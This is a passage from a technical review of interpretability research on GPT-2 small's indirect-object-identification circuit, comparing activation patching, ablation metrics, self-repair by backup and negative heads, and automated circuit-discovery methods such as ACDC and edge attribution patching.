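Zhang and Nanda detected the name movers that every previous version missed by corrupting different words. They kept S2 and either replaced S1 and IO with unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to", or added noise at those two positions. Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric detected all three name movers, while probability with replaced names detected only head 9.9. Logit difference also detected both negative heads under either corruption, but probability and KL divergence detected neither. No combination detected any other head, so the S-inhibition and induction heads disappeared from the lists.

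The 2022 account of the circuit explains the change. After a swap at S2, the sentence still contains both "Mary" and "John", so restoring an S-inhibition head can make the name movers attend to "Mary" again and copy it. When an unrelated name replaces "Mary" at IO, redirecting the name movers does not help because there is no "Mary" to copy. Only a head whose saved output already contains "Mary" can restore the name, and the name movers are the heads that copy it to the output.

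Of the 26 heads, 11 passed the cut-off with at least one of the two corruptions. The other 15 never passed it: 7.3, 0.1, 6.9, the fuzzy induction heads 5.8 and 5.9, the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11, and all eight backup name mover heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda generalise the point by listing what different changes to an IOI prompt can trace.

| Change to "John and Mary … John" | What the experiment traces |
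|---|---|
| "Alice and Bob … Alice" | Where the model represents the particular names |
| "John and Mary … Mary" | Both the name of the indirect object and its position |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | The name of the indirect object but not its position |
| "John and Mary … Alice" | Whether any name is repeated |
| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | All the relevant components |

They suggest small changes when searching for heads, because these isolate what each head responds to, and large ones when checking a finished circuit.

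The second and third rows are both forms of name swapping, and the difference between them probably explains why two papers seem to disagree about the induction heads. Zhang and Nanda detected induction head 5.5 in every version of their S2 experiment. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ranking heads by removal would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26 with name swapping, although 5.5 ranks second with ABC prompts. They describe their corruption as an exchange of the name tokens. If they exchanged the names throughout the sentence, as in the third row, the repeated name stayed in the same place. The induction heads mainly signal where that name first occurred, so their output would hardly have changed and removing it would have had little effect. Zhang and Nanda changed only S2, which moves the first mention of the repeated name.

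### Restoring a head or removing it

Zhang and Nanda only restored heads in corrupted runs, and they left the comparison with removal to later work. Vaidvanathan and colleagues made that comparison. Let $Y(x)$ be the logit difference on the normal prompt $x$, with "Mary" and "John" as the two names throughout, and let $x'$ be the ABC prompt. Write $Y(x, M(x'))$ for a run on $x$ in which head $M$ has its output from $x'$. The effects of restoring and removing the head are

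$$\text{restored} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x'), \qquad \text{removed} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')).$$

If a head's contribution did not depend on the rest of the model, the two would be equal. The difference between them is the *interaction*, the part of the head's effect that depends on whether the other components run on the normal prompt or the corrupted one. The table gives results for all heads except the backup and fuzzy induction heads.

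| Head | Class | Effect when restored | Effect when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.85 | −0.83 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.13 | 0.51 |
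| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 (fuzzy) | Duplicate token | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 2.2 | Previous token | −0.01 | 0.06 |

Head 9.6 has the second-largest positive effect of all 144 heads when restored, but removing it improves the logit difference, so someone who tested only removal would class it with the negative heads. Head 8.6 shows the reverse pattern, ranking first when removed and 133rd when restored.

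The published ranks of the 26 heads limit how large the other heads' effects can be, so Zhang and Nanda's cut-off can be applied to these results. Among the restored effects, five heads pass: the three name movers and the two negative heads. Zhang and Nanda detected the same five by logit difference when they corrupted S1 and IO, which suggests that the pattern is reliable. Head 9.9 alone accounts for about half of the variance, and if it were left out of the calculation, the backup head 10.10 would also pass.

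When the researcher removes heads, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 10.7 and 11.10 clearly pass the cut-off, while 3.0, 7.3 and 9.6 are too close to it to call. The S2 swap detects the same six clear cases plus 9.9. With the same ABC prompts and metric, a researcher can therefore find the end of the circuit by restoring heads or mostly its middle by removing them.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if everything after the head is linear, and that its maximum size grows with the distance between the two prompts' activations. This fits their rankings of all 144 heads, where the rank correlation between restoring and removing was 0.919 with name swapping but only 0.509 with ABC prompts, which differ more from the original. Using a closer pair of prompts makes the two tests agree more closely, but also hides any head whose output is the same on both prompts.

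*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case, that each test misses a kind of mechanism the other finds. It adds that both tests find all the parts whose effects add together. The paper therefore supports running both tests.

Some connections in the circuit have small interactions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, changed an S-inhibition head and a name mover in the same run and tested whether the name mover's effect on the logit difference still held. With the name mover's output fixed, its effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts met both of their size criteria in all eight templates. They consider the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. They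 also changed one upstream head at a time, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues changed the prompt for the whole model.

### Choosing a metric and a prompt

Zhang and Nanda recommend name swapping wherever a suitable replacement exists, because the corrupted prompt is still ordinary text, and noise only where none exists. They recommend logit difference as the metric, accept KL divergence as reasonable, and generally advise against probability. Their results for this task support the advice on metrics, because logit difference was the only one of the three to find both negative heads in every version of the S2 and the S1-and-IO experiments. They also suggest corrupting different words in turn, which changed their lists of detected heads more than any change of metric did.

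Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, since this takes little extra compute compared with running the model, and agreement between metrics is stronger evidence than any single score. Where the metrics disagree, the two trust logit difference most. Logit difference is a mostly linear function of the residual stream, so a head that adds 1 to it gets about the same score regardless of what the other heads have done, whereas the head's effect on probability depends on them. Log probability reduces this dependence, but it stops rising once the model is nearly certain and can't distinguish a head that raises the logit for "Mary" alone from one that raises the logits for every name.

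Logit difference can also produce false positives. A corrupted model often gives the wrong name a high score. A patch that simply damages the model may lower that score, which raises the logit difference without making the right name any more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two names' logits separately. They also warn against using accuracy and other all-or-nothing measures to search for heads, because many heads contribute a little and such measures would detect only the one that happens to change the answer.

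Later work has mostly followed the advice on metrics. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count characters, rejects probability for repair experiments because probability is too sensitive to small logit changes once the correct token is no longer among the top predictions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit difference for IOI. KL divergence led to the same broad conclusions in its experiments, but sometimes became infinite in another model, Pythia-160M, because very small probabilities rounded to zero.

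Rounding also affects KL divergence in GPT-2. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found numerical errors in 19–59% of the edge scores in their circuit analyses of GPT-2 models. A corrected formula removed almost all of these errors. The standard formulas lose accuracy when two distributions are almost identical, because they subtract nearly equal numbers. In the standard 32-bit format, for the simpler families of distributions they tested, most results were wrong by at least 1% once the true divergence was near $10^{-7}$. An effect of 0.12, as in the worked example, is far too large for this to matter. But a search with a very low threshold might keep or discard components with almost no effect because of rounding alone.

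## Why do the backup and negative heads come and go?

Ten of the 26 published heads are backup or negative name movers, and their inclusion depends most on the method used. Zhang and Nanda detected both negative heads in 7 of the 12 versions of their experiment and never detected a backup head. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only after removing the three name movers, which lowered the logit difference by just 5%. Researchers call this kind of recovery self-repair. After an ablation, later components change their outputs, which makes up for part of the loss.

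### What changes after the knockout

After ablating the name movers, Wang and colleagues again measured each head's direct effect on the logits. The negative heads lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, raised it. Heads that had raised the difference slightly in the intact model now raised it the most. Both changes helped the model keep its logit difference.

The eight backup heads behaved differently from one another before the knockout, and only 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resembled name movers. The main text of the 2022 study describes head 9.7 as copying the name at S2, which would favour the wrong answer, but an appendix states that it "writes negatively", which could mean that it lowers that name's score and so helps.

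Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have changed their behaviour when the name movers were removed. All the heads in a layer read the same input, so 9.0 and 9.7 never receive the output of 9.6 or 9.9, which are in the same layer, or of 10.0, which is in the next. Their own outputs therefore stay exactly the same, and their measured effect on the logits can change only because later MLP blocks and the final normalisation treat those outputs differently. For these two heads, "backup" describes only how they ranked after the name movers were removed.

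*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the knockout on its own prompts, where the logit difference started at 2.57 and fell by 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the two groups do substitute for each other. The paper also removed the name movers while holding a set of likely backup heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference then fell sharply, so changes in those heads' outputs had been compensating for much of the loss.

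### What head 10.7 does in ordinary text

The negative heads contribute to the recovery in a different way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out how in *Copy Suppression* by studying head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. In their account, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

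They tested the account in several ways:

1. They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which 10.7 had the greatest effect. These account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a word from the context, and 10.7 attended to that word and suppressed it.
2. They calculated from the weights what the head writes when it attends to a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most.
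3. They calculated which token the head attends to when the residual stream predicts a particular token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token. The match was much weaker when they used the token's embedding in place of the prediction, so the head is not just looking for a repeated word.
4. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. What remained preserved 76.9% of its direct effect, measured by KL divergence against mean ablation.

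The 76.9% figure depends on the measure, and drops to 45% when the measure is the size of the change in the model's loss on each word, whether up or down. The deletion procedure is also fairly lenient, since its separate parts preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. A stricter version, in which the head's attention could depend only on the predicted token, preserved 25%, or 61% after adjustments. Copy suppression is the head's main function, but the simplest description of it omits a lot.

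On IOI, the name movers write "Mary", which already appears in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it. The head does the same to copied words elsewhere, but here it looks like a mistake because the copied word is the right answer. McDougall and colleagues also found that removing 10.7's direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. This fits the 2022 guess that negative heads help the model hedge, although they consider why such heads form an open question.

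### How much of the recovery is lost suppression

If head 10.7 suppresses whatever the name movers write, removing the name movers should leave it with little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from ABC prompts. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with attention to IO exceeding attention to S1 by 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

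They measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the knockout ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The share of the repair due to head $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}.$$

The two negative heads account for 39% of what the attention heads recovered. This figure does not cover normalisation or the MLP blocks.

Much of the remaining 61% comes from backup heads, which the name movers influence in the opposite direction. McDougall and colleagues combined the name movers' output weights with the later heads' attention weights for 141 names.

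| Class | Attention to "Mary" when the name movers write "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Change after the knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More | Lowers its score | Lowers it less |
| Backup | Less | Raises its score | Raises it more |

The name movers therefore suppress the backups in the intact model. It is less clear which part of their output carries this signal. When the researchers removed the obvious candidate, the part that raises the logit of "Mary", most backups responded much as before. Even for 10.7, the rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more than this part. Losing the "Mary" signal explains why 10.7 would stop opposing the right answer, but not why Wang and colleagues saw it start to help.

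The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a word, the model predicts that word less strongly, so head 11.10 suppresses it less. When 10.7 is ablated, 11.10 suppresses the word more, so a test that removes one negative head at a time can understate the effect of each.

### Self-repair beyond this task

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the same thing happens in ordinary text. They studied GPT-2 models, Pythia models and Llama-7B, mostly on a million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They defined self-repair as

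$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and replacing its output brings that to zero. Without repair the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has supplied 0.3.

For each head, they averaged this over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied enormously between tokens, from hardly any to so much that the model did better without the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same improvement when they removed head 9.6, which is part of the IOI circuit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

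Part of it does not involve any other head. Before calculating the logits, the model normalises the residual stream, which includes dividing it by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a head whose output goes only to the final stream

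$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

With $S/S'=1.02$, the first term adds 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The choice of ablation therefore affects how much of this repair occurs.

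Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but advise against treating the number as precise. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, because a few tokens with tiny direct effects would otherwise dominate the average. Normalisation also can't explain which IOI heads change places. It multiplies every direct contribution by the same factor, so it can't turn head 10.7's contribution from negative to positive or change how the heads rank.

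The MLP blocks also contribute, because their neurons can partly cancel a head's output, as copy suppression heads do. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the head may stop the neuron from subtracting, in which case the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In the final MLP block, a small number of neurons often accounted for most of this effect, but the neurons differed between prompts.

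### Does a backup switch on?

Knocking out the name movers shows what another head does when they are present and when they are absent, but not when their signal is partly reduced. Suppose that signal has strength $P$, normally 1, and three imaginary heads contribute as follows.

| Head | $P=1$ | $P=0.5$ | $P=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup that switches on below 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup that contributes $1-P$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
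| Negative head that contributes $-0.5P$ | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

The two backups look identical in a knockout experiment and differ only in the middle column. The negative head's contribution also rises linearly as the signal weakens, although the head was active throughout.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, filled in the middle column for the real circuit. They took 300 pairs of IOI prompts that were identical except that the two names had changed places. In each pair they moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 gradually from their normal values towards their values on the other prompt. If $a$ is a head's normal output and $a'$ its output on the partner prompt, the head's output at dose $\lambda$ is

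$$a(\lambda)=\frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,a+\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,a'.$$

A dose of 1 is the normal run and −1 is a complete swap, in which the two name movers push for the wrong name. At 0 they sit halfway and favour neither. At each dose the researchers replaced a later head's output with its value on the partner prompt, run at the corresponding dose, and recorded how much of the logit difference disappeared. This is the head's contribution, $E$. They predicted that it would follow a straight line,

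$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the head's contribution at the halfway point and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. A negative slope means that the head helps more as the name movers help less, and they call such a head a counterweight.

The lines were fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1, with one slope shared by both prompts in a pair and a separate "own" term for each prompt. Only heads in layers 10 and 11 can receive the altered signal, so heads 9.0 and 9.7 are left out.

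| Head | Class in the published circuit | Slope $\gamma$ | Passes their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Not in the circuit | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative | −0.035 | No, the response is curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
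| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, the response is flat |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, the response is flat |

Seven of the ten heads pass, and all seven are counterweights. The lines also predicted the results at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which the researchers had left out of the fit. Only two of the 40 averages at these doses differed from the predictions by more than two standard errors, both for head 10.7. The researchers traced the curve in head 11.10's response to head 10.7, through which 11.10 receives much of the name movers' signal. When they fixed 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became linear and its slope nearly quadrupled.

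Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the seven heads are already sensitive to the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation exposes this sensitivity rather than causing the heads to detect damage and switch on to repair it. The comparison of weights is consistent with this. Across the ten heads, the slope's size correlates at 0.818 with how strongly the name movers' output can feed into a head's query, but not with the connections to its key or value. This suggests that the name movers affect the later heads mainly by changing where they attend, as McDougall and colleagues had proposed.

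### How far the counterweight account reaches

The evidence against a sudden switch is good, at least for these seven heads. It doesn't show that the responses are exactly linear, because the held-out doses lie between the fitted ones and another smooth curve might fit equally well. Most of the responses level off beyond a complete swap. Ordinary mean ablation of 9.6 would also fall outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the prompt pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9, so the line doesn't cover every knockout.

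A negative slope also does not show that a head opposed the name movers in the intact model. In the made-up example, the backup that contributes $1-P$ has a negative slope but contributes nothing in the intact model. It can accurately be called a backup, because of what it does after the ablation, or a counterweight, because of how its contribution changes. The path-patching results had already established that head 10.7 opposes the right answer in the intact model, but the slopes alone do not show whether the other heads do.

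Also, only four of the eight published backups pass the test. Two are flat, and the test can't reach the other two. The three backups with the smallest slopes, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, belong to the group that already looked like name movers before the knockout. They may be weak name movers that move up the ranking when stronger ones are knocked out. Head 10.10 also looked like one in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' repair experiment, where it was close to the cut-off without any knockout. But the graded swap leaves 10.0 in place and inserts a wrong name, so a small slope here doesn't rule out a larger change when all three name movers are knocked out.

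By this test, some class labels look arbitrary. Head 10.0 is one of the three name movers, yet it responds to the other two more strongly than four of the backups do. So does 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues label a backup although Wang and colleagues did not list it. The classification also depends on the reference used for the calculation, since all ten heads pass with an alternative one. When the researchers left out the normal dose, two heads stopped passing and 8.10, which the swap can't affect, started to pass. The large response of 10.7 is much more secure than the small ones.

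Head 10.7's slope is more than three times the combined slopes of the six backup heads, while the negative heads supplied only 39% of the repair in the earlier measurement. These figures need not conflict, because McDougall and colleagues measured direct contributions after a knockout, while Ahmad and colleagues measured each head's total effect, including its influence on later heads, after a swap. A swap makes 10.7 actively helpful by giving it the wrong name to suppress, whereas a knockout only removes the right name.

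Normalisation also mattered less in the graded experiments, explaining at most 4.5% of the response in the four larger models that make up most of the study. This doesn't refute the estimate of about 30%, because a swap replaces one ordinary output with another and so need not shrink the residual stream as an ablation often does. The researchers did not report the same check for GPT-2 small.

### Why a model would have such heads

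Copy suppression, normalisation and fixed slopes explain what happens during an ablation, but not why training produced heads that can stand in for one another. Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout during training, which might favour spare capacity.

Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer on prompts about facts, a later attention layer increased its support for the model's preferred answer, and late MLP blocks opposed that answer less. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout too. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. Testing that directly would mean training the same model with and without dropout, which none of these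 studies did.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines a draft of the answer in the residual stream. Several heads can copy a name, but the earliest one usually does so, and its output signals to the later heads that a name has already been copied. If the early head is missing, the signal to copy a name is still there and a later head responds to it. In support, Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. The backup heads moved names on IOI prompts too when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

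The hypothesis fits the name movers better than the rest of the circuit. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that previous token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired in the same way, and that it is hard to see S-inhibition heads as refining one answer in successive steps. The hypothesis is also compatible with a fixed slope, since a later head could do less in proportion to how much an earlier one has already done.

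### Idle heads and the list

Idle heads are a problem for any procedure that examines only the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly idle backup head and a head that never does anything can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same lack of effect when removed. Any score based only on those measurements must then rank the two heads equally, however large the sample. Removing the name movers distinguishes them.

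The researchers tested this on the real backups by ranking the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. The score below is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random head that isn't one of the eight backups, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the ranking measures | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
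| Size of the effect once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect after their removal | 0.941 |

Backup heads are identified by their increase in importance after the knockout. Looking only at the damaged model is not enough, because heads that were always important still rank highly there. The high score is partly due to Wang and colleagues also selecting these heads by measuring them after a knockout. Even so, the ranking does not cleanly separate the eight backup heads from the rest. Its average precision, which penalises other heads near the top of the ranking, was only 0.557, though the best intact-model method scored just 0.098.

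Which heads appear also depends on which heads are removed. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the score for finding the eight backups fell to 0.40 on average, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore compensate for the loss of particular heads, rather than for any damage to the circuit.

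Most heads on the list are less affected by this problem. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they remain detectable even if repair hides part of their effect. Heads near the cut-off are more vulnerable, because differences in how much repair each receives can put one above it and another below. Repair can also be complete on a narrow task, and then even an important head could disappear from the results.

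How the ten disputed heads are classified depends a good deal on the order of the tests. A researcher who measures direct effects in the intact model will list 10.7 and 11.10 as working against the right answer and will probably leave out the backups. If the same researcher removes the name movers first, the backups qualify and 10.7 appears to support the right answer. Wang and colleagues combined both results in one list, but the name movers are the only heads they describe removing before a second search. They do not report looking for backups after removing the S-inhibition heads, so the list may be more thorough at the end of the circuit than in the middle.

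## Which heads do automated searches find, miss or add?

Wang and colleagues decided by hand which heads to remove before each new search. An automated search replaces these decisions with a fixed rule, so it can test tens of thousands of connections. But the researcher still has to choose a replacement value, a metric and a cut-off, and these choices affect which heads the search returns.

### How ACDC cuts the graph

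ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, first sets the current circuit $H$ equal to the full model $G$, then deletes edges from $H$ until only the important ones remain.

1. Start at the output and work back towards the input, so that each node comes before the nodes that feed it.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace its value with its value on an ABC prompt. Edges cut earlier keep their replacement values.
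3. Calculate how much further this moves the output from the full model's: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)$.
4. If the increase is smaller than the threshold $\tau$, cut the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. After testing every edge, discard any that no longer lie on a path from the input to the output.

A head belongs to the resulting circuit if at least one of its edges survives. The threshold limits how much removing each edge can increase the divergence but not the total increase, so many small increases can add up to a large divergence.

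The order of the tests matters when two heads can substitute for each other. ACDC cuts the first one it tests because the second is still intact and compensates for its removal. The second then has no substitute, so ACDC keeps it. By default, ACDC visits later heads first at each node, so it tests the output edges of the backup heads in layers 10 and 11 before those of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. This makes it more likely to keep the name movers. The reverse order could favour the backups, since removing the name movers from the intact model does little damage. Conmy and colleagues report that the order sometimes changes their results.

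### Nine heads, and more at lower thresholds

For their main IOI example, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 prompts from one of the 2022 templates, with a threshold of 0.0575. It found nine heads, all in the published circuit. Nine heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would all be on the published list about once in 18 million draws, so the agreement is not luck. But the search used ABC prompts, as the 2022 study had, so it was not a fully independent check.

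The nine heads include name movers and S-inhibition heads. In one passage, the paper lists the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, as the third class found, but in another it lists them as missing. They are probably missing, because in the 2022 account they act through the induction heads, which the first passage does not mention. In total, 17 published heads are missing, including both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

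At lower thresholds ACDC finds more of the published heads, but also heads that Wang and colleagues did not list.

| Threshold | Previous token heads | Negative heads | Heads outside the published circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0575 | Probably missing | Missing | None |
| 0.03 | Found | Missing | The paper reports many "less significant heads" |
| 0.00398 | Found | 10.7 and 11.10 found | Several, including 9.2 and 11.11 |

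At the lowest threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. No threshold in the table gives all the published classes without extra heads.

KL divergence should in principle keep the negative heads in the circuit, because removing one from the intact model changes the output. But ACDC measures divergence after earlier cuts, when removing a negative head can bring the output closer to the full model's. Suppose the full model gives IO, S and a third token logits of 2, 0 and 2, and earlier cuts have lowered IO to 1, for a divergence of 0.12. Cutting a negative head that lowers IO by 1 then restores the original logits and returns the divergence to zero. ACDC makes this cut at any threshold, although both the negative head and the components cut earlier matter in the full model.

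Conmy and colleagues give essentially this explanation. It fits edges that ACDC tests late better than it fits the direct edges from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the output, which ACDC tests early, when it has removed few other edges. A threshold set too high is the likelier reason ACDC removes those direct edges, since both heads appear when the threshold is low enough.

### Changing ACDC's metric and ablation

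ACDC can also use logit difference. It then cuts an edge if

$$\mathrm{LD}(H)-\mathrm{LD}(H_{\text{new}})<\tau.$$

If removing a negative head's edge raises the logit difference, the search counts this as a negative drop and removes the edge, however low the threshold. With this rule, Conmy and colleagues found no negative heads at any threshold. Some small circuits also had logit differences above 15, compared with about 3.5 for the full model.

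One remedy is to match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but this made the search unstable. In one run the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When the logit difference is above the target, the search discards helpful components that it would keep if the difference were below the target. Another rule keeps any edge whose removal changes the logit difference enough in either direction. In principle this would protect negative heads, but it matched the published circuit even less well than ordinary logit difference did.

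To compare settings, the researchers treated the published circuit as correct. For each threshold, they calculated the share of the circuit that the search found and the share of everything outside the circuit that it included. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.5 for a random ranking.

They also tested two older methods. *Subnetwork probing* uses gradient descent to learn a mask, a number for each component that sets how much of its normal output to keep. *HISP*, short for head importance score for pruning, ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. The table gives the IOI results.

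| Metric and ablation | ACDC, edges | ACDC, nodes | Subnetwork probing, nodes | HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, counterfactual | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| Logit difference, counterfactual | 0.589 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| KL divergence, zero | 0.539 | 0.458 | 0.605 | 0.671 |
| Logit difference, zero | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.479 | 0.728 |

Switching from counterfactual to zero ablation lowers ACDC's node score from 0.880 to 0.458, so its ranking goes from a good match with the published list to slightly worse than chance. ACDC scores best in the first row, subnetwork probing in the second, and HISP in the last two.

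HISP's scores with the task metrics are identical to three decimals under both ablations on all five tasks in the comparison. The formula for zero ablation is different, so the scores may match only because the same runs went into both tables by mistake.

Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need a known circuit to compare against. They scrambled the models' attention weights, which should leave no real circuit to find. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) point out in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, that subnetwork probing and HISP still seemed to find circuits that performed well, while ACDC did not. Evidently, a method that learns a mask can assemble a circuit that solves the task even when the model has none.

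### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with edge attribution patching, or EAP, which estimates the effect of every edge from two forward runs and one backward pass. Let $e$ be an edge's value on the normal prompt, $e'$ its value on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ the metric. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

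$$L(e')\approx L(e)+(e'-e)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

The last term is the edge's score. The two forward runs supply $e$ and $e'$. One backward pass supplies all the gradients, because the input to a node is the sum of its incoming edges, so those edges share the same gradient. EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top $k$.

KL divergence from the full model does not work as the metric for gradient-based edge scores. On the normal run the divergence is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used logit difference for IOI.

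On the IOI task, edge attribution patching (EAP) gave mostly negative scores to edges from the name movers, because corrupting those edges lowers the logit difference, and mostly positive scores to edges from the negative heads. Scores for the previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads were centred on zero. EAP ignores the sign of a score when it selects edges, so it can keep a negative head's edges, whereas ACDC with the same metric always cuts edges whose removal raises the logit difference. The metric alone therefore does not determine whether a search finds the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

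Only six edges outside the published circuit had scores beyond ±0.25, so the largest estimates agree well with the 2022 list. EAP had the highest AUC on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third.

This success is surprising because the estimates are poor. Syed and colleagues checked them against exact activation patching in a smaller model that completes Python documentation, because exact patching was too slow for them in GPT-2 small. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large. The worst errors involved edges from the model's embeddings, where the metric curved sharply between the normal and the corrupted value. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept improved the match with the known circuit for that task.

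Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) reduced the error with *integrated gradients*. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input $x'$ and the normal input $x$:

$$\text{score}=(e'-e)^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right|_{x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')}.$$

EAP-IG can detect effects that EAP misses. Suppose the metric is $\min(2a,1)$, where $a$ is a component's activation, 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the activation lowers the metric by 1. EAP estimates no effect because the gradient at $a=1$ is zero. EAP-IG with five steps averages the gradients at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and so estimates a drop of 0.8.

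*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the paper that introduced EAP-IG, argues for judging circuits by more than their overlap with a known circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review of the field, describes the purpose of EAP-IG as finding more faithful circuits. The 2022 study had already shown that overlap and faithfulness can differ, because its naive circuit shares only 13 heads with the published one but matches the full model's average logit difference more closely.

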